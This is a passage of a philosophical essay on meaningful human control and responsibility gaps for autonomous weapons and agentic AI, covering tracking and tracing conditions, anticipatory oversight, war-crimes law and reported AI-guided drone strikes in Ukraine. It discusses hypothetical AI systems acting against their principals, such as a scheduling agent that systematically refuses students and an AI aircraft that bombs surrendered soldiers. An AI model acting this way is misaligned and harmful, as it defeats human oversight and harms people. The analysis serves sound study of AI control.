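This case against libertarianism is weaker than it looks, because a libertarian could locate the free choice in the commander's decision to launch the weapon and hold her responsible for what follows. Compatibilism's advantage is more practical. Engineers can apply its test by changing a system's inputs and seeing whether its behaviour changes, whereas nobody knows how to test for a power to escape causes.

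### Tracking

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea, drawing on philosophers who hold that tools can be part of how people think, as a notebook can be part of how someone remembers. The officer's mechanism then includes the drone's sensors, the software, the screen and the aircraft. This extension does not require accepting that view of the mind, only that the officer acts through these things.

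Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity.

For the facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A viewer watches Federer serve for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. But it had started to rain, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he didn't know, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost. A weapon that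 tracks whether children are at a target must meet a similar test:

1. If children were present, the system would report them.
2. If no children were present, the system would not report any.

A good record does not prove that a system passes. In an example from machine learning research, a program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The officer's 200 verdicts posed the same problem, because they fitted two different readings of proportionality, but engineers can at least test the program with a photograph of a husky in the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not be perfect and that people must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

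The system must also respond to human reasons. If a government forbids strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, for example, the software should stop proposing them. These reasons can come from designers and lawmakers as well as the operator, so a self-driving car should obey traffic laws even when its passenger would rather it didn't. Designers can also meet this condition by simplifying the system's surroundings. A car that handles cyclists badly may still respond to the relevant reasons if it drives in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

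### Tracing

The requirement that a mechanism be the agent's own becomes the tracing condition. This condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver who may be unable to brake in time when a pedestrian steps out. His responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink even though he knew he would be driving.

When a person uses a complex machine, someone else may be responsible for the outcome. Airliners, for example, have systems that steer them away from a collision in a split second, although the pilot can override them. A pilot who failed to check beforehand what the system would let her do may be responsible if it later prevents her from avoiding a crash. But she has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did a poor job, that person may be responsible. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that their users can check.

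Tracing requires at least one human involved in the design or use of the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A system can pass the tracking test but fail this one. Suppose the officer's software responds to everything it should under present conditions. Its programmers know where it would go wrong but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but believe the software never goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe such a split and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, because no one person understands both the software's limits and their own responsibility for its use. The split is also dangerous because,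 if the fighting moves to a city where the software works badly, the programmers could foresee the failures but wouldn't think it was their job to prevent them.

Tracing can also succeed when tracking fails. A commander launches a weapon that cannot distinguish an ambulance from a lorry. She knows this and accepts that she will have to answer for the result, but she hopes that no ambulance will come. Her knowledge and acceptance satisfy the tracing condition, but tracking fails because she wants to spare ambulances and the weapon would behave the same way whether or not one came.

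Now suppose she doesn't care about ambulances, and uses the weapon because breaking the law gives her a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that both conditions are satisfied, since the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. They see this as a deliberate unlawful attack for which she is plainly culpable. It makes sense that control is compatible with wrongdoing, since a murderer controls his knife. But it is odd that the callous commander has meaningful control and the hopeful one does not, when both launched the same weapon in the same place. This result also fits badly with a condition that refers to relevant moral reasons.

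### The conscious human, earlier in the chain

Neither condition requires a conscious decision about each strike. The roboethicist Peter Asaro argued that a human must decide on every attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda disagreed, arguing that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch a weapon already have enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be distant in space and time, but doubt that following procedures is enough.

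They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. She must compare its accuracy and explosive power with those of weapons that humans operate, and judge whether it can comply with the law in the place where she would use it. She must decide how closely people should supervise it and whether her staff could switch it off at once. She also needs to know whether the enemy could take it over and how well its operators have been trained. She could be ordered to consider all this and still be unable to do it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude from such cases that, in general, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The officer with twenty seconds per target has little ability to judge each one, despite having the authority to refuse.

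Tracing therefore restores much of the human agent that the agency assumption describes, but at an earlier point and in a weaker form. It requires someone who understands the weapon and sees that others may blame them for what it does. This person need not be thinking about how the weapon works or who may be blamed when it fires, and need not have any particular rule of war in mind. The requirement fits the defensible version of premise 2, which also concerns what an agent can become aware of.

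The tracing requirement has a weaker and a stronger reading. By definition, it is enough for someone to be "in the position to understand" the system. A commander who has never read the manual would qualify, and tracing would then identify a person to blame without making anyone safer. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a system may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not in fact feel that its actions are theirs, however strict their legal duties. This stronger reading requires actual awareness, with the awkward result that a commander could end her control over a weapon by refusing to feel responsible for it. It is still the better reading if the aim is prevention, since only people who realise that they are responsible for the weapon will take steps to stop it from doing harm.

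### Near reasons and good reasons

A system can respond to some of a person's reasons and not to others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later sorted reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work the next day. A partly automated car may respond perfectly to a near reason, such as her intention to brake now. But if it carries on at full speed when she has stopped watching the road, it fails to respond to her more distant plan of getting home safely. On this view, more automation can mean more human control, as long as it serves people's distant reasons better.

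Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes two rules suggested for such a car. The car responds to a near reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one, and among the near reasons that pass this test, it responds to the nearest. For example, the car lets a driver called Lucy take the wheel when she wants to, but takes control back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction.

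Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer these rules as an illustration, but a weapon that followed them would be dangerous. If a child has just run into the street, that is a reason not to fire, yet the rules would favour a plan to take the town by Friday because the plan is a more distant reason. The law of war is also a distant reason, and it should override the plan because it is more important, regardless of its distance.

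Herman Veluwenkamp has asked whether a system should respond to the reasons that move people, which philosophers call motivating reasons, or to good reasons, which they call normative reasons. An officer who approves a strike out of revenge has a motivating reason for it, but revenge does not count in favour of the strike. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because guidance control does. An addict has a motive every time he takes a drug, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

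If Veluwenkamp is right, the callous commander's weapon fails the tracking condition, and her case is no longer odd. She is still to blame, however, so blame cannot depend on tracking alone. His reading also implies that a weapon would meet the tracking condition if it refused a lawful order because of good normative reasons that nobody in the army accepted, yet few people would say that humans were in control of it.

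Kozlovski objects that people are sometimes entitled to act on bad reasons. For example, a gambler might tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to bet his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from clear that the car should reject the command. One remedy is the "moral operational design domain" of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, which specifies in advance the situations in which a system should operate, on moral as well as technical grounds. Within such limits, a car might reject a command to run over a neighbour's flower bed but accept any destination its passengers choose. An army could require a weapon to respond to the protected status of an ambulance while leaving the aims of the campaign to commanders.

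### When reasons do not settle what to do

These proposals all assume that once people have agreed on the relevant reasons, those reasons favour one course of action. Kozlovski argues that they often do not, because two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. For many people, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would not settle the choice, as it would if the two careers were equally good.

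Proportionality is likely to produce such cases, since it has no common unit for lives and military gain. The officer could reasonably approve or refuse some strikes, and lowering the estimated deaths by one would not settle which she should do. Kozlovski's own military example is a commander whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages. Commanders have sometimes negotiated with mutineers and sometimes executed them. A program could give every consideration a number and calculate the best response, but the numbers would be invented, and more information or computing power would not change that.

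This is a limited problem for the tracking condition. A system can respond to reasons by avoiding every option that they clearly rule out, and nobody could ask more of a person in the same position. But there must still be some way to choose between the remaining options. One method is to adopt a more precise standard, such as a maximum number of deaths for each type of target. Another is to commit to one option, which the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks can give a person a new reason to choose it. If she is right, calculation cannot replace that part of the decision, although a commander could make the commitment months earlier, as a policy.

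The problem is worse for the tracing condition. Suppose software recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, in a case where the reasons don't settle the matter. A doctor who has to justify this recommendation needs to know more than that A is younger, because other facts favour B. In Kozlovski's example, a meal planner picks a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy, but cannot explain why creaminess matters more than the pear's sweetness. An explanation that cites only one such fact may still show that the system did not rely on a clearly bad reason, which may be enough to settle whether anyone is to blame.

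Human experts often can't explain such choices either. But a doctor who makes the choice herself at least knows there was one to make, which she may never learn if she accepts a recommendation. Kozlovski believes such cases are widespread and calls for research on real systems to show it.

### Oversight before the system acts

AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without asking permission for each, make it even harder to find a moment of decision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people must also oversee such systems in advance. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent answers her messages and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. It turns down each student for a sensible reason, such as a full diary, but over a week it turns down students more often than anyone else. She is committed to mentoring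 students and would never have wanted this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal.

Under anticipatory oversight, the overseer writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda before the agent starts. It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she reviews the agent's actions, finds what she left out of the agenda, and revises it for the next round. In Mecacci's terms, the agenda makes the agent track her distant reasons.

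Rules of engagement already do some of this for soldiers, but military mistakes can be harder to put right. The research leader can apologise to her students and offer them new appointments, whereas an army may discover that its agenda overlooked pumping stations only when a district has lost its water. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulations and say that people should not deploy a high-risk agent until they can oversee it properly. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control when people produce them only to satisfy a regulator.

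Veluwenkamp had raised a problem that affects this account too. Some good reasons apply to everyone. If civilian deaths count against a strike, they do so for the officer, the programmer and the commander alike. Because they all share this reason, a weapon's responsiveness to it cannot show who controls the weapon. His preferred solution is to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible.

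Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to a particular person because of her roles. The research leader has a reason to make time for these students because she is their supervisor. Even a duty that rests on universal reasons enters the agenda through her position. They accept that their account therefore applies only to cases in which someone has such a role.

The reply works for mentoring, since another supervisor would have other students. It works less well for the officer, because the rule against excessive civilian harm applies equally to her, her commander and the colleague who relieves her, and the software responds to it equally for all of them. To tell them apart, one has to ask who set the limits, who knew the software's weaknesses and who was on duty. These are questions about tracing, so Veluwenkamp's solution seems better.

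### Weapons that nobody is watching

Some military systems leave people no opportunity to make decisions while the system is operating. A cyber defence may act too fast for anyone to follow, and a swarm may do too many things at once. An underwater drone may do so little for weeks that its operators stop paying attention. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for such systems. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

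Commanders would first practise with the system in simulation at a human pace, with the cyber defence slowed down and the drone's voyage sped up. With advice from experts, they would then set out what the system may do. Devitt thinks a commander is responsible for the result only if she decided freely, knew what she was authorising and was capable of judging it. If her staff gave her partial information to get her signature, the directive would be as doubtful as one from a patient whose doctors had misled him.

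Devitt reports that studies have mostly failed to link care directives to the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life are complicated and change quickly with the patient's condition. She replies that armies can restrict a machine to functions for which planning is feasible, and that the machine will not change its mind. This helps only in part, since care directives failed largely because circumstances changed, and circumstances change quickly in war too. The two cases also differ morally, because patients decide what may happen to their own bodies, while the people near a target have agreed to nothing. A military directive can establish that the commander is responsible, but it cannot give her the authority that a patient's consent gives a doctor.

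Wood (2026) goes further and defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He argues that if control required a human to direct every attack, armies would also have to give up many missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. He therefore rejects the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to weapons. His counterexample is an office thermostat. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and will fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat cannot respond to this reason for turning up the heating, yet it is under its owner's control, and if he forgets to adjust it, he is at fault.

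Instead of tracking, Wood relies on limits that people set beforehand. An anti-tank weapon might recognise tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations, but be unable to tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from building sites and send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their machines. They can also restrict how far it flies, how long it operates and which signals it treats as a target. Wood considers a weapon used within such limits an extension of its user's will.

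He disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than he suggests. They apply the tracking condition to the whole arrangement of people and equipment, and they allow designers to meet it by simplifying the surroundings. An anti-tank weapon that flies only where every large vehicle is a tank may well meet their condition. They rejected using the robots of 2018 in unpredictable surroundings, but left open the possibility that later weapons could meet the condition there.

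Disagreement remains about what people must control. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with criminal negligence. The shooter does control the gun, but not whom the bullets hit, which is what matters to the people who might be hit.

Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know their weapon's weaknesses, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. Even then, his method depends on facts that can change. Suppose the commander sends the anti-tank weapon over farmland at night, and the farmers have begun to harvest after dark because aircraft attack anything that moves by day. She decided consciously and carefully, on good evidence, but the weapon will still destroy a combine harvester. Once it is in the air, nobody who learns about the harvest can call it back.

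## Being held responsible, taking responsibility and sharing it

Suppose the anti-tank weapon attacks the combine harvester and kills the farmer driving it. His widow asks who is responsible. The commander can truthfully reply that she sent the weapon at an hour when farmers had always stayed indoors, and that nobody had told her about the night harvest. The engineers can reply that they had warned the army about large farm vehicles. According to premise 3 of the agency assumption, only someone who can grasp rules and consciously act on them can be held responsible for keeping or breaking them. The commander and the engineers can all do that, yet it is hard to say who is responsible for the farmer's death.

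### What the widow might mean

In 1996 the American philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two things people may mean when they call someone responsible. They may mean that an act shows what the person values or what she is like, which philosophers call attributability. Or they may mean that others can fairly make demands on her, and blame or penalise her if she doesn't meet them, which is accountability. David Shoemaker later added answerability, which means that others can ask for her reasons for an act and expect her to defend them or admit that they were bad.

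An officer who bombs a school out of hatred is responsible in all these ways, but a person can be responsible in one way and not another. A six-year-old boy who hides his sister's doll is answerable, since his parents can ask him why he did it, but he is not accountable in the way an adult thief is. The farmer's death reveals little about what the commander values, because she took care to avoid such deaths. She still owes the widow an account of why the army used a weapon that cannot distinguish a harvester from a tank. She deserves blame only if she should have taken more care, for instance by asking someone who lived there.

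Courts deal mainly with accountability and have their own standards for it. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, adds institutional responsibility, which people have because of the post they hold. He also distinguishes prospective responsibility, a duty to see to something in future, from retrospective responsibility for what has already happened. The commander had a prospective responsibility to find out how people used the farmland. If she did all she could to meet it, she deserves much less blame afterwards.

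### What makes a strike a war crime

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the treaty provides otherwise. A person intends a result if she means to bring it about or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. To convict the officer of attacking civilians, a prosecutor must therefore prove that she meant to attack people she knew to be civilians. Proof that she approved the strike and that civilians died is not enough.

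Suppose that she approves a strike on a building in which only families live, and several of them die. Her guilt depends on what was in her mind:

| The officer's state of mind | Guilty of attacking civilians? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that only families live there and wants them dead | Yes | She means to attack civilians |
| She knows this and hopes that their deaths will frighten the city into surrender | Yes | Her further motive makes no difference |
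| She suspects it but approves anyway | Disputed | She is reckless, and courts differ on whether that is enough |
| She takes it for a weapons store because she did not look at the second photograph | No | She is only negligent |
| She takes it for a weapons store and has good reason to trust the software | No | She has made an honest mistake |

The dispute about recklessness matters for automated weapons because their users often know that the system makes mistakes but not when it will make one. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient under an older rule prohibiting "wilful" attacks on civilians, in the case of Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Article 30 of the Rome Statute is usually read more narrowly.

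It is also a war crime to attack a military target knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who never learned about the pumping station lacks this knowledge. According to a note in the court's official list of the elements of crimes, the attacker must also have made the value judgment herself. Read literally, the note favours the officer who clicks from habit, because she never weighed the harm against the advantage.

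Suppose the software mistakes a bakery's flour lorries for an ammunition convoy. The officer accepts the identification and approves the strike, which kills the drivers. Neither she, her commander nor the programmers intended to attack civilians, and the software has no intention that a court could recognise. Nobody is guilty of a war crime, though the officer would have been if she had approved the strike knowing that the lorries carried flour.

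Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, replies that this is nothing new. A soldier who fires at a vehicle they honestly believe is an enemy tank commits no crime either. Heller thinks an accountability gap should worry people only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify targets less often. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the law already leaves many civilian deaths unpunished but disputes that this is inevitable. She blames a legal framework aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and the belief that some mistakes are simply part of war.

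She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Armies publish few statistics on how often their people pick the wrong target, and human and machine errors cause one another. The software may misclassify the flour lorries because of how someone labelled its training pictures, and the officer may then miss the mistake because she has only twenty seconds. Bo's criticism is convincing, but without the statistics nobody can show that the gap is growing either.

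By May 2025, when Bo was writing, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She expects courts to shift their focus from people who carry out attacks to people who fail to supervise them, and from direct intent to awareness of risk. That would cover a commander who kept using software after learning that it confused lorries, but not the commander whose weapon killed the farmer. She probably shouldn't be covered, because criminal punishment for an unforeseeable accident would be unjust.

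### The machine that nobody could predict

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). People had traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it did. Matthias argued that this becomes unfair once a machine learns from experience, because its makers and operators can no longer predict, even in principle, how it will behave. Society can either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harm for which nobody is responsible in any of the traditional ways.

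His argument infers innocence from unpredictability too quickly. A casino owner cannot predict a single spin of the wheel but can predict fairly well what a year of spins will bring in. Someone who walks a savage dog through a playground without a lead doesn't know which child it will bite, and is to blame precisely because he doesn't know what it will do. Miller applies the same reasoning to weapons. If politicians and commanders used a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. He adds that designers, manufacturers and operators who had this information share the responsibility.

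Miller's reply succeeds where the danger is obvious. It is weaker for a weapon that has passed every reasonable test, has killed only combatants for two years, and then attacks a wedding for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. The commander knew there was some risk, but so does anyone who drives a car. If she is to blame for taking that risk, it must be because no army should take it, and that claim needs a separate argument.

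### Sparrow's three candidates

In the best-known version of the problem, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007, *Killer Robots*) imagines that an aircraft flown by an AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The AI had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would tie up troops. A court would try a human pilot who did this for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible in the pilot's place and concludes that no one could.

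Sparrow starts with the people who designed and programmed the aircraft. If they were careless, they may be to blame. But if they warned the army about the aircraft's limits, the army accepted the risk. He also argues that a really autonomous system will make choices its programmers neither foresaw nor controlled, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

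The comparison with parents is the weak point here. The makers of a weapon can choose its goals, test thousands of copies and sell them to an army, and parents do none of this with a child. Engineers who build an aircraft that can treat surrender as a logistical problem have left out something that any competent engineer would have thought of. They may not have chosen this attack, but they had a prospective responsibility to prevent attacks of this kind. Sparrow can still reply that some engineers will have done everything anyone could ask of them.

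The next candidate for responsibility is the commander who sent the aircraft, since armies already hold commanders responsible for weapons that go astray. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair as weapons become more autonomous. He writes, in a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

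In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputed that commanders lack control. He argued that a commander who can choose between launching the weapon and keeping it on the ground has control over whether it harms anyone, even if something else makes a choice in between. In the same way, a general has some control over what his troops do although each soldier decides for himself whether to shoot. Schulzke also replies to Sparrow, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. The military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels, and Schulzke thinks it can do the same when the subordinate is a machine.

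Himmelreich is right that commanders have this control, but responsibility also requires knowledge. A man who lends his neighbour a ladder controls whether she can fall off it, but nobody blames him if she does. Commanding a machine also differs from commanding troops. When a soldier shoots a prisoner against orders, the general may be responsible for poor discipline, and the soldier is responsible for the murder. If a machine takes the soldier's place, the general is no more responsible than before, and it is not obvious who bears the responsibility that the soldier would have had.

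Sparrow's last candidate for responsibility is the machine. He argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as a fit object of punishment, and that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this step and argues for punishing robots. Besides causing suffering, punishment can correct the offender and publicly declare that an act was wrong, and an army could in some sense do both with an aircraft by retraining it after a public inquiry. But the declaration would be addressed to humans, and the retraining is what Fuller called acting upon something. It would be odd to describe that retraining to the dead soldiers' families as punishment.

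Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes his own choices but isn't fully responsible for them. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard objects that this middle position is incoherent. He argues that there is no responsibility gap, because either the aircraft makes genuine decisions and is responsible for them, or it doesn't and the decisions belong to the people who built and sent it.

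That is too simple, because children and dogs do occupy the middle position. They make choices but aren't fully responsible for them. Still, people don't usually think that a dog bite leaves a gap in responsibility. They ask whether the owner was careless, and if he wasn't, they call it bad luck. The farmer's death seems to be a case of this kind. The killing of the surrendered soldiers is different because it looks like a crime, and if the army had sent a human pilot who did the same thing, the pilot would have been responsible.

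A responsibility gap in the strict sense is narrower than the debate suggests. It arises only when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it with the same information, and everyone who built, tested and launched the machine took proper care. This could happen, but far more often someone was careless or accepted a known risk. Miller says there is arguably no moral gap, only a legal or regulatory one, and that seems correct for most cases.

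### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict, but they think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility. If nobody would otherwise be responsible for a weapon's actions, a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for them before anyone uses the weapon, even if this agreement were her only link to what it later did. In return she would have the privileges of her rank.

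The proposal has practical advantages. The widow would know whom to hold responsible, and a general who expects to go to prison if the weapon attacks a wedding will want to see the test results and may decide not to use it.

In 2022, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejected the proposal because it treats blame and punishment as things a person can volunteer for. A mother who offers to go to prison in place of her son may be admirable, but her offer doesn't make her guilty, and a judge who accepted it would be punishing an innocent woman. The same is true of the general if she did nothing wrong. Her consent may remove her own complaint about the punishment, but it doesn't make her deserve it. A government could also benefit greatly from having a volunteer to blame, because people might then stop asking who ordered the weapon.

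Kiener thinks that people can take on answerability instead. He compares this to consent, which changes what others may do simply because someone gives it. By saying that she will answer for the weapon, the general gives its victims a right to demand explanations from her and gives herself a duty to provide them. She can do this before or after the harm happens, and nobody has to pretend that she is guilty.

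David Enoch's 2012 argument about taking responsibility draws on Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would still think badly of the driver if he felt no differently about the death from a passer-by who saw it happen. Enoch concludes that the driver ought to take responsibility, and that doing so makes him responsible in a way he wasn't before. If he refuses, he can be blamed for refusing, though not for the accident.

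Enoch holds that people can take responsibility in this way only for things close to their own agency, in what he calls its penumbra. The penumbra includes the unlucky results of a person's own actions, and perhaps what her children or her country do, but not an earthquake on another continent. The commander who launched the anti-tank weapon is in much the same position as the lorry driver. A general in a distant ministry whose only connection with the weapon is the blank cheque she signed is not in that position, and it's doubtful that her signature could put her there.

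When someone agrees to answer for something she doesn't control, whether she is responsible or only liable depends on what she has accepted. An insurance company agrees in advance to pay for a driver's accidents, and nobody thinks this makes it responsible for his driving. If the general promises only that the army will pay compensation, she has accepted the same kind of liability, which is still useful because the farmer's widow may need the money. But she can't make herself blameworthy just by agreeing to take the blame.

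Answerability is more than liability, but it can be empty too. Suppose the widow asks why the weapon was over her husband's field, and the general can say only that she doesn't know and takes full responsibility. Politicians often say this and change nothing. To answer properly, the general must be able to find out how the weapon was tested and who chose the field, and to stop the next flight. If she accepts blanket responsibility without these powers, she gives the victims someone to complain to and little else. With them, she has control over the programme, though not over the individual shot. The tracing condition similarly requires someone to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

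### Responsibility for what people do together

Sparrow examined his candidates for responsibility one at a time, as though one person had to take the pilot's place. Miller thinks this is a mistake, because killing in a modern army is usually a joint action. In his example, a soldier sees a man digging in the distance and reports that he may be laying a bomb. A drone flies over and films him from several angles. The drone's crew examine the pictures and conclude correctly that it is a bomb. Their commander gives the order, and the operator fires.

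The five people in this story kill the man together. They share an end, that he should die if and only if he is laying a bomb, and each acts to bring it about, relying on the others to do their part. Miller concludes that each is individually responsible for his own contribution and that all are jointly responsible for the killing. He doesn't mean that a group mind is responsible, or that each person has only a fifth of the responsibility, just as two men who drown a third together are each fully responsible for murder.

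Software can replace the analyst who studies the pictures, but in Miller's view it can't share her responsibility. He holds that AI systems have no consciousness and no intentions, only functional states like those of the immune system, and so no mens rea. He adds that they don't share the group's end in the right way, because the software that identifies the bomb would do so whether or not anyone was going to fire. This second argument depends on how the software works, and an AI agent that plans an operation with people would be a harder case. The first argument won't satisfy anyone who doubts that responsibility requires consciousness. But no army or court at present treats software as a colleague who shares the blame, and Miller's account is useful even if that changes.

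It is useful because it shows how an army could prevent a responsibility gap. Responsibilities attach to posts, and people can redesign posts. If software now does the analyst's work, an army can give someone the duty to check its results against new images, and enough time to do so. That person then has a new prospective responsibility and will be at fault if she neglects it. Miller would also allow courts to hold a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome to which many people contributed. Commanders would normally receive heavier punishments than subordinates, and someone who merely failed to report a colleague could also be liable.

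Miller distinguishes two cases in which a human can only stop the weapon. Against a large number of attacking aircraft, far from any civilians, nobody can judge every shot. He thinks one informed decision about whether to let the system begin can be enough, as long as someone can still shut it down. He finds it harder to justify a weapon that must react to a single attacker close to civilians when the operator has a stop button but no time to think. He places the responsibility on the commanders who decided to use the weapon in such conditions. He thinks weapons that nobody can override ought to be banned, which would include Wood's anti-tank weapon.

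Miller's account applies only to people who share an end, because joint action requires one. The soldier, the analyst and the operator do. A student who was paid by the hour to label pictures of lorries, and never learned what the pictures were for, doesn't share that end with them, and neither does a firm that makes computer chips for sale to anyone. If the student and the firm are responsible at all, it must be for carelessness about how others would use their work.

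### When agency belongs to the whole system

Like Noll, Hälterlein and Weber deny that one can separate the human contribution from the machine's. Their paper, *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, draws on feminist studies of science and technology to argue that people and learning machines constantly adjust to each other and that agency arises from the whole assemblage. They examine a demonstration screen for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to build highly automated combat aircraft. The screen is meant to show how an operator would stay responsible. They find that users are inclined to accept the system's recommendations and cannot trace how it reached them. Time spent checking also reduces the speed that the air force wants from the system. They conclude that neither effective human control nor the attribution of responsibility is feasible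 unless armed forces give up some of that speed.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), a policy brief for a Canadian think tank, describes such distributed agency as a spectrum, from people making most of the decisions to the machine making most of them. The officer's position on the spectrum can change without anyone giving an order. If the number of proposed targets doubles and her shift stays the same length, the software makes more of the decisions. Bode recommends that armies map where each practice lies and ask whether they are content with it. They might be content with its position for sorting data, but perhaps not for naming targets.

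This is a better description of how armies work than a picture of one commander and one weapon. But it has an obvious danger as an account of responsibility, because if the whole assemblage killed the drivers of the flour lorries, everyone in it can blame everyone else. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this already happens without AI. The person who prepares the target can feel that the commander forced him to give an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander can believe that she relied on good information. Everyone involved can persuade themselves that they are not to blame when civilians die.

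But knowing that many things combined to cause a death does not settle who is responsible for it. Miller counts volcanoes among the causes of harm, although they can't be held responsible. The screen's influence on the officer may be a reason to blame her less and to expect more of the person who designed it, but we still need to ask who is responsible. Bode agrees that international law needs human addressees. She argues that armies have to protect human agency deliberately, because it can shrink even when people's formal roles stay the same.

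If, as Hälterlein and Weber conclude, responsibility becomes impossible to attribute only when an armed force insists on speed, then those who set the pace of the operation can answer for that choice, even if nobody can tell who in the assemblage chose each target. They knew, or could have known, that nobody would be able to check the targets at that pace.

### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no human was steering it. Operators had programmed it to fly to that station. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, it was meant to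 find its exact target by itself once there, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian exile news site's account of the Times report, sets out the evidence. The drone was one of about six, none of them sending radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and carried an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was not encrypted, so investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain and the types of target it had learned to attack. This evidence is good but not conclusive. Nearly all of it comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were, but the report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

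An earlier case is less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report that Ukraine tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and that they killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. If confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported case of its kind, according to the journal, but Miller cites a UN report of a similar attack in Libya in 2020.

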